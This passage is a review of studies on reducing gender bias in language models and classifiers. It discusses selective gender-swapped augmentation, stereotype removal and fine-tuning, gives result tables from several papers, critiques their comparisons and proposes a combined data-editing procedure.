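On all three datasets, classifiers trained on the selected texts were fairer than those trained with full augmentation or substitution. The main fairness measure was demographic parity, which is 1 when swapping the gender words in test sentences does not change the share flagged as toxic or sexist. The researchers kept at most half of the originals and half of the copies, so the training set was at most half the size of a fully augmented one.

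The comparison gives selection an advantage, however, because the researchers report the best of up to 18 mixtures of originals and copies for each ranking method, while full augmentation has only one version. Randomly chosen texts also did relatively well, so some of the gain may come from picking the best mixture. The paper reports that accuracy, measured by how well the classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, fell by no more than 3%, but this follows from the researchers' decision to consider only mixtures within that limit. There was also little room for improvement in demographic parity, since every score they plot is above 0.95.

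Zayed and colleagues also conclude that some copies harm fairness by reinforcing stereotypes. This is plausible, because in a dataset that already has more toxic comments about women than about men, swapping a toxic comment about a man adds another about a woman. But GE cannot identify such copies, because a text and its swapped version have the same score. The copies with the lowest GE gave the worst results, but many of them contain no gender words, so the poor results show that they are useless rather than harmful.

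### Copying only texts with a clear gender

Sobhani and Delany (2024) use a simpler rule in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*. Their program searches each text for nine grammatical patterns that contain a gender word, such as "his name" or "this woman", and copies only the texts it can label as male or female. They fine-tuned BERT to detect offensive language in three datasets.

Each gap in the table is the share of texts about women that the model classifies correctly minus the share for texts about men. If the gap is positive for offensive texts and negative for harmless ones, the model too readily labels texts about women as offensive.

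| Dataset and treatment | Training texts | Gap, offensive | Gap, harmless | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist and sexist tweets, original | 13,000 | 0.093 | −0.086 | 82.7% |
| Full copying | 26,000 | 0.072 | −0.050 | 81.1% |
| Selective copying | 16,000 | 0.039 | −0.060 | 82.3% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets, original | 20,000 | 0.020 | −0.083 | 93.0% |
| Full copying | 38,000 | 0.024 | −0.075 | 92.8% |
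| Selective copying | 24,000 | 0.021 | −0.053 | 92.7% |
| Posts from several websites, original | 28,000 | 0.033 | −0.109 | 80.8% |
| Full copying | 56,000 | 0.011 | −0.068 | 80.5% |
| Selective copying | 36,000 | 0.017 | −0.032 | 80.8% |

Selective copying added 20 to 29% more text, while full copying nearly or exactly doubled each dataset. The six gaps averaged 0.071 in absolute value in the original models, 0.050 after full copying and 0.037 after selective copying. Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. The results are averages over three random splits, but the paper doesn't report how much they varied between splits, so small differences may be due to chance.

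Fewer copies probably worked better because full copying also duplicates texts without gender words, so balanced pairs make up a smaller share of the training data. Developers who copy only sentences with gender words, as Trhlik and colleagues did, already avoid this duplication.

The same program chooses both the texts to copy and the texts used to measure bias, so the measurement misses the same gendered texts as the copying. The program does not recognize names, so a comment that mentions "Jessica" but contains no other gender word is neither copied nor tested. In a set of conversations about Wikipedia biographies, it could assign a gender to only half the texts.

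### Fine-tuning on a few edited passages

In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce bias in BERT with as few as ten passages. They selected the passages with the largest gap between the probabilities BERT gave to a gender word and to its counterpart. They replaced the gender words with neutral words such as "they" or balanced phrases such as "he or she", which is closer to neutral rewriting than to gender swapping. They then trained BERT to predict the replacements.

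The table shows results with passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The ideal is 50 for both bias tests and 100 for the language score.

| Training passages | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2 |
| 10, balanced phrases | 59.4 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
| 100, balanced phrases | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7 |
| 10, neutral words | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
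| 100, neutral words | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6 |

Ten passages with balanced phrases lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 2.7 points, or about seven of the 262 gender pairs. BERT also lost almost four points of language ability. Calculated from the StereoSet and language scores, icat falls from 66.9 to 65.1, so BERT was slightly worse overall. (The paper gives icat scores of 70.3 and 70.4, which do not match its other figures.)

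Choosing the most biased passages was not reliably better than choosing at random. With 100 WikiText-2 passages, random selection gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 54.5, while selecting the most biased passages gave 55.5. Thakur and colleagues do not claim that their method reduces bias in practical tasks.

*DeCAP* (2025), a paper on writing prompts that reduce bias, describes such fine-tuning as mainly suited to models with fewer than a billion parameters and notes that research on larger models has mostly turned to prompting. *LFTF* (2025) still uses fine-tuning but first locates the part of the model to train. It reports less gender bias in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in the two models added to check that the method generalizes.

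Parihar and colleagues select copies by quality instead of bias, discarding the 30% whose meaning is most uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they generate several rephrasings of each copy, group those that mean the same, and calculate how widely the probability is spread across the groups. They chose 30% because it worked best on their corpus, and they warn that the filter may remove useful but complex examples. When they then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 for practical tasks, their method left about as much bias as plain swapping in five of six tests and less in one, so the better copies helped mainly with language ability.

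### Removing stereotypes, then swapping genders

Görge and colleagues combine removal and swapping. They first remove sentences with a high stereotype-strength score, then replace male words with female ones in some of the remaining sentences. They applied this to Small Heap with both the simple swap and the checked swap, which human raters judged more accurate.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the edited text. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. As a control, they also fine-tuned a version of each model on a similar amount of unedited text about men and women.

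The table shows two gender bias tests and one test of ability. BBQ contains questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and a score of 0 means the model does not favor stereotyped answers. HellaSwag measures how often a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Test and model | No fine-tuning | Unedited text | Simple version | Checked version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
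| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50), 0.6B | 52.5 | 51.3 | 56.6 | 53.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 1B | 63.8 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 8B | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| BBQ (ideal 0), 0.6B | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| BBQ, 1B | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| BBQ, 8B | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag (ideal 100), 0.6B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag, 1B | 47.7 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 44.2 |
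| HellaSwag, 8B | 60.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

The checked version improved five of the six bias scores compared with no fine-tuning, but only three compared with fine-tuning on unedited text. Without the second comparison, the editing would have appeared to cause gains that came from fine-tuning itself. The Llama models' loss of ability also comes from fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on unedited text caused about as much loss.

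RedditBias, which compares how predictable biased comments about different groups are to a model, shows the same problem. The 8B model's score improved from −4.75 to −1.16 after training on unedited text, but only to −1.41 and −1.55 after training on the two edited versions. Scores between about −2 and 2 are not statistically significant, so this test cannot rank the three fine-tuned models. On HONEST, which counts hurtful completions, training on edited text gave slightly better results than training on unedited text for the 8B model but not for the 1B model.

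One of the baselines may contain an error. The two Llama models without fine-tuning have identical BBQ scores to four decimal places, which is unlikely for models of such different sizes.

### What happened to the link between jobs and gender

The researchers also had each model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 occupations. They report a directional Demographic Representation score, which can be converted into the female share of the gender words in the completions. Each cell below gives this share first for ten stereotypically female jobs, then for ten stereotypically male ones.

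| Model | No fine-tuning | Unedited text | Simple version | Checked version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 78% / 36% | 85% / 29% | 98% / 85% | 95% / 65% |
| 1B | 73% / 25% | 72% / 19% | 88% / 59% | 87% / 51% |
| 8B | 71% / 21% | 60% / 20% | 85% / 64% | 74% / 47% |

Edited text made female words more common for both kinds of job in every model. For male jobs, the checked version brought the 1B and 8B models close to an even split. For female jobs, it moved all three models further from an even split than unedited text did, which Görge and colleagues call over-correction.

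The difference between the two kinds of job also shrank. In the 8B model it was 40 percentage points after training on unedited text, 21 after the simple version and 27 after the checked version. The other two models showed a similar pattern. In the 0.6B model, part of the drop is a ceiling effect, because its shares were already close to 100%. The odds ratio, which allows for the ceiling, roughly halved in the two Llama models but fell only slightly in the 0.6B model.

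The edited data therefore weakened an association in the Llama models, although the benchmarks did not show this consistently. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once and the test covers only 20 occupations.

### Testing the explanations

The researchers give three explanations for the inconsistent results. The first is that the fine-tuning data were too small to override what the models had already learned. The dataset had 18.7 million tokens, while Trhlik and colleagues put Llama 3's original training text at about 15 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as much. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) offers some support. When Llama 3 8B was given examples in its prompt, its biases still correlated with its built-in biases at 0.90 or higher, regardless of the number of examples or the stereotypes in them. Unlike fine-tuning, however, putting examples in a prompt doesn't change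 a model's weights.

The dataset's small size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same dataset raised the female share for male jobs from 20% to 64% in the 8B model. Fine-tuning on several amounts of edited text would test this explanation directly, but the researchers used only one.

Their second explanation concerns the type of editing and has two parts. The first is that removing stereotypes from new text doesn't make a model unlearn those it learned earlier. This is reasonable, but Zheng and colleagues found that removing stereotypes about women hardly changed GPT-2 even when they trained it from scratch, so prior learning may not be the main obstacle. Görge and colleagues did not train a model on text with only the stereotypes removed, so we can't tell from their results what this step contributed.

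The other part of the explanation is that the swap goes only from male to female, which balances engineers but makes nurses even more female. The job completions fit this well, since the female share rose in all 12 comparisons with unedited text.

The simple version probably also swapped too many words. Small Heap had about 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones, so converting 178,000 male words would have balanced them. Its sentences about men or women contain 1.6 gender words on average. If the simple version converted about 1.5 male words in each of the 190,000 sentences it changed, it converted about 280,000 in total, and 62% of the corpus's gender words would then be female. That would give a representation score of about 0.12, which matches the published figure because the score has no sign and so doesn't show which gender is more common. This explanation is more natural than supposing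 that many changes canceled out. It would also explain why the simple version pushed the models further towards female words than the checked version did.

The third explanation, that the benchmarks are too crude, is partly right. The CrowS-Pairs scores are all consistent with a test of 320 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about five points for a score near 60. Most of the differences between edited and unedited text are smaller than that. However, the clearest result comes from the researchers' own test, which measures almost exactly what the swapping changed. A better benchmark might confirm the improvement, but it might also show that the improvement does not extend beyond the simple sentences in that test.

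### A procedure for combining the methods

These results suggest treating each text according to what is wrong with it. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but experiments support some of its steps.

1. Remove text that is abusive whichever gender it mentions. "Women are bad drivers" should go, while "She is a nurse" should stay. This rule rests on reasoning, and it leaves borderline cases such as "Women are naturally caring", which is a stereotype but not an insult. The evidence for removal, from Trhlik and colleagues, covers toxic sentences but not politely worded gender stereotypes.

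2. Set aside factual text about real people, because swapping can make it false. It is reasonable to expect a model trained on false biographies to repeat the errors, but none of the comparisons measured this. Software that recognizes names and looks them up in a database should find these texts better than a list of words such as "president", although it would still miss unnamed people.

3. Count how often each occupation or activity appears with each gender, then swap in the direction that balances it. With 80 sentences about female nurses and 20 about male ones, a developer can change 30 of the 80 to male, which keeps the corpus the same size. Adding male copies of 60 of them also gives an even split, with 60 extra sentences instead of the 100 that full copying would add. Trhlik and colleagues provide good evidence that gender-swapped copies reduce measured bias, and Sobhani and Delany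 show that a classifier may need relatively few. Choosing the direction separately for each occupation is a reasoned response to the over-correction in the job completions.

The second step limits how many sentences the third can change. If 60 of the 80 sentences describe real women, the developer can swap only 20, which leaves 60 female nurses to 40 male ones. The developer can then look for more real text about male nurses, which takes more work than swapping but adds true content. Swapping a sentence that mentions several occupations changes the gender balance of all of them, so the developer needs to repeat the counts afterward.

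4. Train models on five versions of the corpus: the unedited one, one with only the removals, one with only the swaps, one with both, and one with equal amounts of text removed and duplicated at random. If the developer is fine-tuning an existing model, the original model should also take the tests. The experiments with BabyLM and with the Qwen and Llama models both strongly support the need for such controls. The versions with one edit each would show whether combining removal and swapping is better than either alone, which no study has yet tested.

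Five versions with four random seeds each would need 20 training runs. These would take about 600 hours of processor time with the small BabyLM model, at about 30 hours per run, and more than 10,000 hours with BERT. A developer may therefore want to compare the versions on a small model first and repeat only the most promising ones on the model they intend to use.
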